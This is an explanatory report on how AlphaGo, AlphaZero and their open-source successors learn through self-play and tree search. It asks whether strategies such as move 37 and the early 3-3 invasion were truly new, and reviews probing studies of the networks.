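# Do Go- and chess-playing AI systems pursue goals through strategies no human conceived, and does that make them agents?

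## How do AlphaGo and AlphaZero learn a game and choose a move?

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google. AlphaGo plays the board game Go. AlphaZero, its more general successor, plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil, the first time a program had beaten a professional at the full game without a handicap (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, by four games to one. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it proved decisive.

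All three programs pair a neural network with a search. The network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, change during training until its outputs become useful. The search looks through possible continuations before each move. Each program trains mostly by playing against itself. Whether such play amounts to pursuing a goal, and whether it makes any part of the system an agent, depends partly on how the program gets from a position to a move.

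### The two games

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty crossing of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and stones never move afterwards. The empty points next to a stone or a connected group of stones are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

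In Go, players try to surround empty points, called territory, with their stones. The game ends when both players pass, and the player with the larger area wins. White gets a few points in compensation for moving second. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

Go players count the lines from the edge of the board inwards. A stone on the third line helps secure territory with fewer stones, because the edge forms part of the boundary. A stone on the fourth line secures less territory but has more influence over the centre. Players were traditionally taught that placing stones higher early in the game usually leaves the opponent too much territory along the edge. Play tends to begin in the corners, where generations of professionals have worked out standard sequences called joseki.

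In chess each side tries to checkmate the enemy king, and many games between strong players end in draws. Material is the total worth of a side's pieces, customarily counted as one for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for the queen. King safety is how well a side's own pieces and pawns shield its king from attack. A sacrifice deliberately gives up material for some other advantage. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, described an extreme example in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth for a better position, while the opposing program's evaluation still showed it winning.

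That opponent was Stockfish, a leading chess program whose programmers had written such notions into it by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists material, pawn structure and king safety among the features Stockfish then used to score a position. AlphaZero receives no such features. Its input is the placement of the pieces over the last eight positions and a few facts the rules require, such as whether castling is still legal.

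### The policy network and the value network

No program can play chess or Go by checking every continuation. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues use estimates of about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. These figures imply roughly 10¹²³ possible games of chess and 10³⁶⁰ of Go. A program therefore has to search only a few promising moves each turn and stop partway down each line to estimate who is ahead.

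AlphaGo has separate policy and value networks. The policy network takes in a board position and gives every legal move a probability of being chosen. A move's probability before any search is called its prior. The value network takes in a position and estimates how the game will end as a number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win).

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks in stages, starting with a policy network that learned to predict human players' moves from 30 million positions in games on an internet Go server. The network predicted 57% of moves correctly on positions held back from training. DeepMind then trained a copy of it through self-play, in which a system plays against copies of itself, in this case randomly chosen earlier versions. In this stage, training adjusted the network to increase a number called the reward. The reward was zero on every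 move until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing for captures, territory or a wide margin. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable in similar positions and the loser's moves less probable.

Silver and colleagues describe this stage as moving the policy "towards the correct goal of winning games" and away from predictive accuracy alone, though that goal is the designers'. The self-play copy won more than 80% of its games against the network that imitated humans. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

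DeepMind trained the value network last. The first attempt used complete human games, but the network memorised who had won each one: its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network could evaluate new positions almost as accurately as those it had trained on.

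The published version of AlphaGo takes the priors for its search from the network trained to imitate human players. A copy of that network trained further through self-play was a stronger player but supplied worse priors. The paper suggests this is probably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the copy had narrowed its choice to a single best one. A low prior in AlphaGo therefore means roughly that a human expert would be unlikely to play the move. In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which were trained without human games, it means only that the network's training has so far given the move little weight.

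### One search, step by step

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, guided by the policy and value networks, to explore possible continuations, then plays the move it has explored most. The current position is the root of a tree, and each legal move is a branch leading to the position that follows. The program makes many passes through this tree. Each pass, which the DeepMind papers call a simulation, has four steps.

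1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search takes the branch with the highest score under the rule given below. It repeats this at each new position until it arrives at one it has not examined before.
2. Expansion. The search adds that position to the tree and attaches the policy network's priors to the legal moves there.
3. Evaluation. The value network estimates how the game will end from the new position. The 2016 AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a rollout, a very fast game that a much cruder policy plays out to the end. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use the network's estimate alone.
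4. Backing up. The estimate passes back along the path to the root. Each branch on the way adds one to its visit count and works the estimate into its running average, with the sign reversed at alternate levels, since a good position for Black is a bad one for White.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits at the root. The visit count is more reliable than the average value, because a single bad estimate can give a branch with only two visits a high average.

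The selection rule holds the whole procedure together. In position s, the search picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

The symbols mean the following:

- Q(s,a) is the average of all the estimates the search has collected beneath move a, from the point of view of the player to move.
- P(s,a) is the prior of the move.
- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move so far.
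- "Total visits" is the sum of N over all the legal moves in s.
- c is a number that sets how much weight exploration gets.

The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly or that the search has neglected. Each visit to a move shrinks that move's bonus, while each visit to another move increases it slightly through the square root. Early in a search, the policy network's ratings mostly determine which moves are explored, and later the moves' average results matter more.

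This bonus can lead the search to try an unlikely move. Suppose c = 1.5 and the search has made 100,000 visits from the current position, nearly all of them to a favourite with a prior of 0.5. The square root of 100,000 is about 316, so the favourite's bonus is 1.5 × 0.5 × 316 divided by 100,001, or about 0.002. An untried move with a prior of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 1.5 × 0.0001 × 316 divided by 1, or about 0.047. Its bonus is about 0.045 larger, so the search will try it as long as its starting value is no more than 0.045 below the favourite's average. On a scale from −1 to +1, that is a difference of a little over two percentage points in the chance of winning.

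After one visit, the move's average is the value network's estimate of the position it leads to. Suppose the favourite stands at 0.03. If the estimate for the new move is 0.20, its score is about 0.22, and the search keeps returning to it as long as the estimates stay high. If the estimate is −0.10, the search drops the move, probably for good. A low rating from the policy network determines how long a move waits for its first visit but has very little influence after that.

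In this example, the favourite has almost 100,000 visits, and the new move must overtake that count before time runs out to be played. If the search finds the new move too late, the program may play the favourite and discard what it has searched beneath the new move, because it keeps only the part of the tree beneath the move it plays.

The starting value of an untried move also matters a good deal, and the sources disagree on it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, sets it at Q = 0. The *Alphazero Primer*, by the developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, gives the same figure for AlphaZero and explains it as the value of a draw. But an earlier post by the same developers, *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018), reports that AlphaZero counts untried moves as lost, at −1.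 The confusion may come from the use of two scales, since zero means a draw on a scale from −1 to +1 but a loss on a scale from 0 to 1.

The starting value of untried moves strongly affects how soon the search tries an improbable one. If the favourite's value stays at 0.03, a move with a prior of one in ten thousand gets its first visit after about 50,000 simulations with a starting value of 0, but only after about 47 million with a starting value of −1. A starting value of 0 also means that a player who is losing, with a favourite at −0.2, say, will try every legal move at least once, because each untried move begins with a better score than the favourite's. Leela Chess Zero starts an untried move at the average value of the position it branches from, minus a set amount, which keeps the gap between untried moves and the favourite about the same whether the game is going well or badly.

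In AlphaZero, c rises slowly as the search goes on, as Charles University's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021) also notes. This gives neglected moves a better chance late in the search. The Leela Chess Zero developers had been considering a similar change because their program, which kept c fixed, would settle on one move in very long searches and never switch.

Conventional chess programs of the period used alpha-beta search, which assumes the best reply at every turn, so a move's value comes from a single position at the end of a single line of play. One badly misjudged position can then distort the whole search. AlphaZero instead averages its evaluations of the positions it searches beneath a move, and Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors therefore tend to cancel out. It also examines far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second in chess compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

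### What training teaches the network

AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks into one that outputs both move probabilities and a value, and AlphaZero kept that design. Training starts from random weights. The program plays itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before each move in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero. For each position, it stores the share of search visits each move received and the game's result.

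These are the training targets. The policy output learns to match the search's visit shares, and the value output learns to predict the result. In symbols, training adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1), v is the value the network predicted, π(a) is the share of visits that move a received, and p(a) is the probability the network had given it. The first part is smallest when the prediction equals the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares.

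The search usually picks better moves than the network alone, so training the network to imitate the search makes it stronger. A stronger network then makes the next search stronger. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.05, but the search finds that the move works and spends 40% of its visits on it. The training target for that move is now 0.40. After training, the network gives the move a higher probability in similar positions, so the search visits it sooner. Over millions of games, a move that started with a low probability can become the network's first choice.

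For that to happen, the search first has to try the move, and the short searches used in training make this hard. After 1,600 visits, the bonus for an untried move with a prior of 0.0001 is only 0.006. AlphaGo Zero's designers therefore added random noise to the priors at the root during self-play. Each new prior is three quarters of the network's figure plus one quarter of a random share, drawn so that a few moves get most of the noise. If our improbable move draws a share of 0.2, its prior for that search rises to 0.05, five hundred times the original. The search abandons most such moves because they turn out to be bad, but the good ones enter the training data. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program also picks its moves at random in proportion to their visits, which keeps the games varied.

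In AlphaGo, the result of each game directly adjusted the policy network, making the winner's moves more probable. In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the result affects the policy only indirectly. It trains the value output, which guides the search, and the policy output learns to match the moves the search favors.

The designers gave both programs the rules of the game but no strategy, which DeepMind describes as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The search uses the rules to work out exactly what position each move leads to, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. AlphaZero therefore doesn't have to learn what a move will do to the board, only whether the resulting position is good.

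### From AlphaGo to KataGo and Leela Chess Zero

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was similar to the one that had beaten Fan Hui but had larger networks. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. It used the newer training algorithm but still started its training from human games.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned without human games. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. After a second run of 40 days with a larger network, it beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaZero followed at the end of that year, using the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but training separately for each. Training for chess took nine hours on some 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. In a 100-game match against Stockfish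 at one minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) published a fuller evaluation in *Science* that confirmed and updated these results.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero is slightly stronger at Go than AlphaGo Zero, although it does not use the board's symmetry. This claim rests on a match that AlphaZero won 60 games to 40 against the AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the one trained for 40.

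DeepMind has not released these programs, and much of the later research uses open-source versions. KataGo is the main one for Go. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 50 against comparable methods, and trained a very strong program in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Part of the saving comes from extra outputs, such as predictions of which player will end up owning each point, which speed up learning but are not used to choose moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) targeted KataGo because it was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

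Leela Chess Zero does the same for chess, and volunteers donate the computing time for its self-play. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it beat Stockfish by 53½ to 46½ in the May 2019 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, after losing the previous final by one point. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) notes that it passed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) calls it the strongest neural chess engine available today, based on the championship's 2026 results.

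### Three things "AlphaZero" can mean

In a sentence such as "AlphaZero gave up a pawn in order to attack", the name "AlphaZero" is ambiguous, and much of the argument about agency depends on what it refers to.

The name of a system like AlphaZero may refer to the frozen network, which is the trained network alone, with weights that no longer change. This network can play without search by choosing the move to which it assigns the highest probability. AlphaGo Zero's network played this way at a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. That is just below the 3,144 rating of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which used a full search. The Leela network also plays strong chess without search. Sandmann and colleagues ran it as a bot on the website Lichess, where it reached ratings between about 2,100 and 2,300. Other researchers have found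 signs of learned look-ahead in the Leela network, meaning that it represents future moves in its own computation without any external search.

The subject may also be the network combined with its search, which is what plays matches. Adding the search raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185, and with that gap the network alone would almost never beat the full system. The full system explicitly compares possible continuations, using exact knowledge of the rules. Its weights stay fixed while it plays, so it learns nothing from one game to the next.

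Or it may be the training process, in which the system plays games against itself, stores the results and uses them to adjust the network's weights. Winning or losing a game changes how the system will play in future only during this process. The training process does not compete in matches, but it explains why the network favours the moves it does.

In this report, behaviour counts as goal-directed if something selects it because it tends to bring about a particular outcome. Agency is the capacity to act rather than merely produce effects, though accounts differ on what acting requires.

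## Which strategies were new to human players?

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, played in Seoul on 10 March 2016, is the move people most often cite as beyond human imagination. Players' reactions, Google's own figures and later programs' evaluations of the move are on record, but they don't all support the same conclusion.

### Move 37

Lee had a white stone on the fourth line from the right edge of the board. AlphaGo, playing Black, placed move 37 diagonally next to it, on the fifth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. The defender often responds by pushing along beneath the attacking stone, which gives the defender territory at the edge and the attacker a row of stones facing the centre.

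The shoulder hit was a standard move against a stone on the third line. Each stone the defender adds there secures two points along the edge, and players thought the attacker's influence was worth that much. On the fourth line, each added stone secures three points, which conventional teaching held was too much territory to give away.

AlphaGo had already broken other conventions in the same game. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, points to move 13, which AlphaGo played at the top of the board although professionals always extended along the bottom first. Move 15 was a peep, which threatens to cut through a gap between enemy stones, and players usually save that peep for much later. In Kierulf's reading, move 37 made these earlier choices work, and AlphaGo ended up with about ten points of territory in the area. Move 37 was therefore partly a follow-up to moves 13 and 15.

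Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it because he assumed someone had relayed the move wrongly. Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous October, first found the move odd and then beautiful, and said he had never seen a human play it. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. A player quoted by Google Arts & Culture went further than Fan Hui and claimed no experienced human would ever have played it.

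Lee said at the press conference that he had never felt he was leading and that AlphaGo had played a near-perfect game (British Go Association, *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!*, 2016). In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) wrote that he was still amazed by the moves AlphaGo came up with, and that a game as complex as Go requires a program to be creative as well as calculating.

These reactions show that the move surprised some of the world's best-informed people, but they are weaker evidence that nobody had ever thought of it. Redmond recognised the shape immediately and thought it was in the wrong place.

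### What "1 in 10,000" measures

After the match, Google announced that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". The figure is an estimate of how likely a human player was to choose that point in that position. People sometimes mistake it for AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning, or of the move's chance of working.

Google did not name the network behind the figure, but it is almost certainly the prior probability that AlphaGo's policy network gave the move. Within AlphaGo, only the policy network and the crude policy used for rollouts had learned to predict human moves. The rollout policy is a less likely source because it picked the human's move just 24% of the time, as Silver and colleagues report.

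In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe the online games behind that network as amateur games, which affects what "a human" means here. A professional with two hours to think might have been either more or less likely to find the move. The network's first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, but that doesn't show how accurate its estimates were for very unlikely moves.

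A prior of 1 in 10,000 is also not unusual in itself. After 36 moves, about 325 of the board's 361 points are still empty. If the network gave 97% of its probability to the ten most likely moves, the remaining 315 or so would have an average prior of about 1 in 10,000, and most of them would be terrible. Move 37 stood out because the search still chose it despite its low prior.

The search could do this because a low prior mainly delays a move's first visit. After that, the search relies more on the average of the evaluations beneath the move. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* infers that the move must have had a very high average value to overcome its prior. That average came partly from the value network. For the match against Lee, DeepMind had trained this network on the results of fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, repeating the procedure several times.

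The policy network, trained on human games, gave the move a very low probability. The value network had learned from self-play which positions tend to lead to a win, so it could rate the resulting position highly even though people would seldom have reached it. This is how a program that started from human games could play moves outside the human repertoire.

KataGo, which learned through self-play, supports this explanation. One of its recent networks gives move 37 a probability of roughly 25% before any search. A network without AlphaGo's bias towards human habits doesn't need an enormous search to find the move, because it is already among the first candidates. The low figure in 2016 reflected the habits of the human players whose games AlphaGo had learned from, and is little evidence of how hard the move is to discover.

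### Did the move win the game?

Hassabis thinks so. In his 2026 anniversary essay, he writes that a hundred or so moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

Later programs support a more modest view of move 37. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) gives KataGo's analysis of the game, in which KataGo would have played one other exchange first and then the same move. That is strong evidence that the idea was good. But in analysis by recent versions of KataGo, the balance of the game hardly shifts over move 37 and the next few moves, Lee's reply was sound, and Black had other moves about as good. Move 37 therefore can't have decided the game on the spot.

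*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* also concludes that the move did not win the game, citing expert commentators who thought Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. But Lee said he never felt ahead, and AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage late in the game. The commentators may have misjudged the position, as they had misjudged the move.

The move may have hurt Lee in a way that a program's evaluation doesn't capture. The fifteen minutes he spent on his reply were an eighth of his two hours of main time. By the last quarter of the game he had to make each move within a minute, and he seemed to make mistakes for lack of time. AlphaGo had more time left. It's unclear how much of this was due to one move, but a surprising move uses up a human opponent's time and unsettles them even when their reply turns out to be fine.

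Move 37 is best described as a very good move, but probably not the only good one, and not the turning point of the game. KataGo's analysis deserves more weight than Hassabis's recollection, because KataGo is much stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo and Hassabis is describing his own company's win.

### Lee's move 78

Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played an equally improbable move. He was playing White and losing when, at move 78, he played a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones, near the centre of the board. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79 and resigned after move 180. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) quotes Redmond calling the move "really brilliant" and crediting it with the win.

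Google gave Sedol's wedge in game 4 the same odds as move 37, 1 in 10,000. A post in the online discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* recalls an interview in which Hassabis put the chance lower, so both figures are probably order-of-magnitude estimates. Move 37 became famous as an inhuman move because of this kind of estimate, yet a human found the wedge during a game.

Lee's wedge may not have been sound. In a reply to apetresc (2016), *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a strong amateur reported that two professional commentators could not make it work against correct play, although the Chinese champion Gu Li had reportedly called it divine. Later analysis suggests that AlphaGo's move was good but changed little, whereas Lee's turned the game around even though it may have been refutable. The low prior for each move shows only that it was unexpected.

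Two dramatic moves are also a poor basis for a general claim about novelty. By the middle of a Go game, the position has almost certainly never occurred before, so nearly any move is trivially new. It is more interesting whether the idea behind the move had a precedent. Corner sequences and openings offer better evidence of this, because players have recorded and taught them for generations.

### Moves that players knew and rejected

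The early 3-3 invasion probably changed ordinary play more than move 37 did. Players often begin in a corner on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from both edges. A stone there faces the centre and leaves the corner beneath it open. The opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, diagonally underneath, and make a small living group, but the player with the 4-4 stone gets a wall of stones facing outwards in return.

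Every serious player knew this invasion, but teachers warned against it in the opening because the wall gave the other side too much influence. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo*, published in April 2017, describes how AlphaGo changed the sequence. In the textbook version, the invader finishes with some exchanges that make the corner safe but also strengthen the wall. AlphaGo left those exchanges out, so it took the territory while conceding only moderate influence. Its corner was slightly less secure, but it could still either escape along the side or complete the sequence later, and the opponent could not prevent both.

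So the invasion point and the basic sequence were already known, but AlphaGo's timing was new, as was leaving the corner unfinished. At least one professional had tried the idea in an official game by the time DeepMind's article appeared. 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, an amateur study of the program's published games, calls the missed invasion the biggest blind spot in human Go.

DeepMind gives an even starker example of a rejected idea. According to a Go proverb, the second line brings only defeat. In one game, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, gaining just four points at the side while its opponent became stronger outside. But the stones separated two enemy groups, and AlphaGo slowly reduced the opponent's influence from above and below until it was winning. Most players would have dismissed this sequence as soon as they saw so many stones on the second line.

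AlphaGo sometimes returned to an old human fashion. A player can approach an opponent's corner stone on the 3-4 point either low, on the third line, or high, on the fourth. Japanese players of the 19th century used the low approach, and the high one became more popular in the 20th century. AlphaGo Master strongly preferred the low approach, which a modern professional might have found unfashionable but a player from 1850 would have found familiar. A later set of AlphaGo's self-play games appeared to favour the high approach again.

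AlphaZero's chess mostly belongs under this heading too. *Game Changer* (2019), by Natasha Regan and the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, is the standard study of its games. In these games, AlphaZero often pushed a rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board, all the way up to the defences around the enemy king and left it there. The pawn takes squares away from the king and remains a danger for the rest of the game, even without an immediate attack.

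Sadler and Regan also describe long-term sacrifices for activity, meaning freedom of movement for the pieces. A conventional sacrifice aims to force checkmate or win the material back within a few moves. AlphaZero would give up a pawn or more and then play quiet moves while the opponent's pieces remained stuck. The four-pawn sacrifice that David Silver described is an extreme example.

Human players already knew both ideas. Bent Larsen, a Danish grandmaster of the 1960s and 1970s, was known for pushing his rook's pawns. Mikhail Tal, who became world champion in 1960, made sacrifices whose consequences he could not fully calculate. Garry Kasparov wrote in a 2018 editorial for *Science* that he was pleased AlphaZero had a dynamic style like his own. Players could learn from AlphaZero how often such ideas work. It used them regularly against Stockfish, which punished unsound attacks more reliably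 than any human could, and it won the match without losing a game.

### Moves without a known precedent

The best candidates for new strategies are specific corner sequences. One comes from the Magic Sword, a complicated family of joseki (standard corner sequences). Usually, one player takes the corner and the other takes the side. DeepMind reports that AlphaGo, playing White, often let Black shut it in, taking territory while Black built a wall. White then approached the wall from outside and could attack it if Black did not reinforce it. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, played the new line in a tournament game and won.

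AlphaGo Zero provides stronger evidence because it had seen no human games. Silver and colleagues tracked which corner sequence it played most often during training. After ten hours it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in a form that they note is also common in professional play. It later discovered and came to prefer a different variation. They report that by the end of training it favoured previously unknown variants of joseki, the standard corner sequences.

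That claim is fairly credible. Fan Hui co-wrote the paper, and it prints the sequences in full, so any professional could have pointed to an earlier game that contained them. Silver and Hassabis (2017) add in *AlphaGo Zero* that some of the program's new moves resembled those the earlier AlphaGo had played against Lee and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. If a program that learned without human games arrived at similar moves, they were not accidents of one training run. Silver and Hassabis were promoting their own system, though, and they use "creative" to describe how the moves look to people.

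Evidence from individual games has a similar problem. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan assures readers that White's 20th move in one of the program's games against itself is not a misprint. World champions Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang told him that an earlier exchange in the same game was unusual but lost nothing. Many of AlphaGo's surprises may be like that exchange. Professionals habitually consider only some of the playable moves, and a program that doesn't share their habits will sometimes choose one of the others without gaining much by it.

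When two enemy stones approach a 4-4 stone from both sides, people have long answered by wedging between them and the corner stone in a shape that 361points traces to an 1881 game. AlphaGo Master usually made a solid connection instead, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, tended to attach a stone to one of the attackers. Zero never played the old human shape in the games DeepMind published. It may have tried that shape in training and dropped it, since the published games are a tiny fraction of the millions it played. The two programs' different responses are a reason not to treat either one's usual move as definitively the best.

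### Moves that players already made

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what human players already knew. Silver and colleagues list five joseki, the standard corner sequences professionals play, that appeared in its self-play, including the small avalanche. After three hours of training, it focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive and balancing territory against influence. It later dropped some of the corner sequences it had favoured, much as professionals do when they find something better.

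AlphaGo Zero learned these things in a different order from humans. A ladder is a zigzag chase, sometimes right across the board, in which one side keeps a group down to its last liberty or two. Beginners learn it in their first lessons because the pattern is so simple to follow, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only much later in training.

The original AlphaGo had trained on human games, so when it played a well-known joseki (a standard corner sequence), it was probably repeating what it had been shown. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, so it must have rediscovered the joseki it shares with human players by playing the game. This overlap suggests that human players had already found much of what works in the corners, though they had missed some things.

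In a few hours of computation, AlphaZero also arrived at many of the opening moves that human chess players had developed over centuries. Silver and colleagues found that during self-play it discovered and frequently played all twelve of the openings most popular with human players. Its preferences among them shifted during training.

Some Go players see Go Seigen, the Chinese-born master who dominated Japanese Go in the mid-20th century, as a forerunner of AlphaGo. In a famous 1933 game against Honinbo Shusai, the leading figure of the Japanese establishment, he scandalised traditionalists by placing his first three stones on a 3-3 point, a 4-4 point and the centre point. He and his friend Kitani Minoru were developing a new style of opening that put speed and influence across the whole board ahead of secure corners.

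Go Seigen's opening only partly resembles AlphaGo's 3-3 invasion. He started on the 3-3 point of an empty corner, which is a different move from invading there beneath an enemy stone, and nothing in that game anticipates AlphaGo's shortened sequence. But he was already willing to judge a stone by its effect on the entire board, even when players were taught that the move was bad locally. This willingness is a large part of what professionals later admired in AlphaGo, and his example counts against the idea that humans could not think this way.

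### How far "never conceived" is true

Game records show which moves people played, but not which ones they considered and rejected, and strong players reject far more moves than they play. A search of the records can therefore support the claim that nobody had played a move before, but it is nearly impossible to establish that nobody had conceived of it. Fan Hui's remark that he had never seen a human play move 37 supports only the weaker claim that nobody had played it.

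On that weaker reading, the claim is true of some specific sequences, especially AlphaGo Zero's late corner variations and probably the new line in the Magic Sword. It is false for most of the broader ideas, because players already had words for influence, sacrifice and the 3-3 invasion and had thought carefully about each. Many of their opinions turned out to be wrong, or at least too rigid. Google DeepMind (2017) quotes Zhou Ruiyang saying that AlphaGo's play made professionals feel freer and that no move was impossible any more.

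The programs' main novelty was therefore in how they valued positions. This is less exotic than a strategy beyond human thought, but it was still a considerable achievement. Generations of professionals had judged that the wall left by an early 3-3 invasion was worth more than the corner. AlphaGo evaluated the trade differently, and once professionals had seen its shorter sequence, they could understand the idea well enough to play it themselves.

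## Can novelty be measured without relying on experts' surprise?

Experts' surprise is only a rough guide to what people knew, so researchers have looked for firmer evidence in AlphaZero's network, grandmasters' attempts to learn from it, and seventy years of professional Go games. Each method compares the program with some stand-in for human knowledge, and the results depend a good deal on which stand-in the researchers choose.

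### Reading human concepts from the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested when familiar chess ideas become readable from the network during training. For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers chose the weights to bring the sum as close as possible to a known quantity, such as Stockfish's score for king safety. If the same weights also predict the score well for new positions, the layer contains information about king safety that a weighted sum can extract.

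The team took its concepts from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation and added 116 of its own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions. They did this for every layer of the network, and for versions saved over a million training steps. For comparison, they fitted probes to the raw board input and to an untrained network with random weights.

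Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 training steps. From then on, accuracy rose quickly across roughly the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off. The team also tried to predict the network's value output from Stockfish's concepts. Material and space began to matter at about 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility contributed little before 32,000. When the team used only piece counts, the implied piece values settled near the textbook ones after 128,000 steps, although AlphaZero had learned only through self-play.

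A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. McGrath and colleagues stress in their 2021 preprint that the method measures correlation, not causation. For example, probes could read one of Stockfish's scores, called imbalance, from early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, and the score had almost no weight in predicting the network's value. A probe can also miss a concept the network has, if a weighted sum can't extract it.

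The bigger limitation for measuring novelty is that someone has to define each concept in advance. Probing can estimate how much of human chess the network contains, but it can't identify anything else there. A few results hint that there is something else. Late in training, Stockfish's scores for threats and material became harder to predict from the network, even as AlphaZero got stronger. The later layers also added little information about the concepts tested. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these layers either select moves or compute features missing from their list, but probing can't show which.

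The team also compared how AlphaZero's and human players' first moves changed over time, using entropy, which measures in bits how evenly choices are spread. White has 20 legal first moves, and the untrained network spread its probability almost evenly over them, at 4.32 bits. Training reduced this to 2.86 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. Human openings became more varied over time. Recorded games from before 1800 nearly all began with the same pawn move, at 0.33 bits, and top players had reached 1.87 bits by the end of the 20th century. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human records come mostly from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

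Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a thoroughly studied opening, Black has two third moves that many experts consider equally good. The network gave one of them a prior of about 90% in two runs, and gave the other a prior nearly as high in two more. If an unusual preference appears in only one run, it may be an accident of the random starting weights rather than a discovery about chess.

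### Finding concepts nobody had defined

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts without defining them first. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations and used AlphaZero's search to find it.

For a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones. The researchers ran the positions along both lines through the network and looked for a vector v that satisfied

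v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every depth t

Here z⁺(t) is the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the activations after t moves of an inferior line. The product v · z is a weighted sum, as in a probe, so the condition means that some quantity, which might correspond to the activity of a side's pieces, is always at least as high in the line AlphaZero prefers as in the inferior one. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

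Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which pushes most entries to zero. A vector of all zeros also satisfies the formula as written, so the optimisation needs a further requirement to exclude it. The researchers compared the preferred line with several inferior ones that branched off at different depths, which made a chance fit less likely. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to find ideas the program had learned late.

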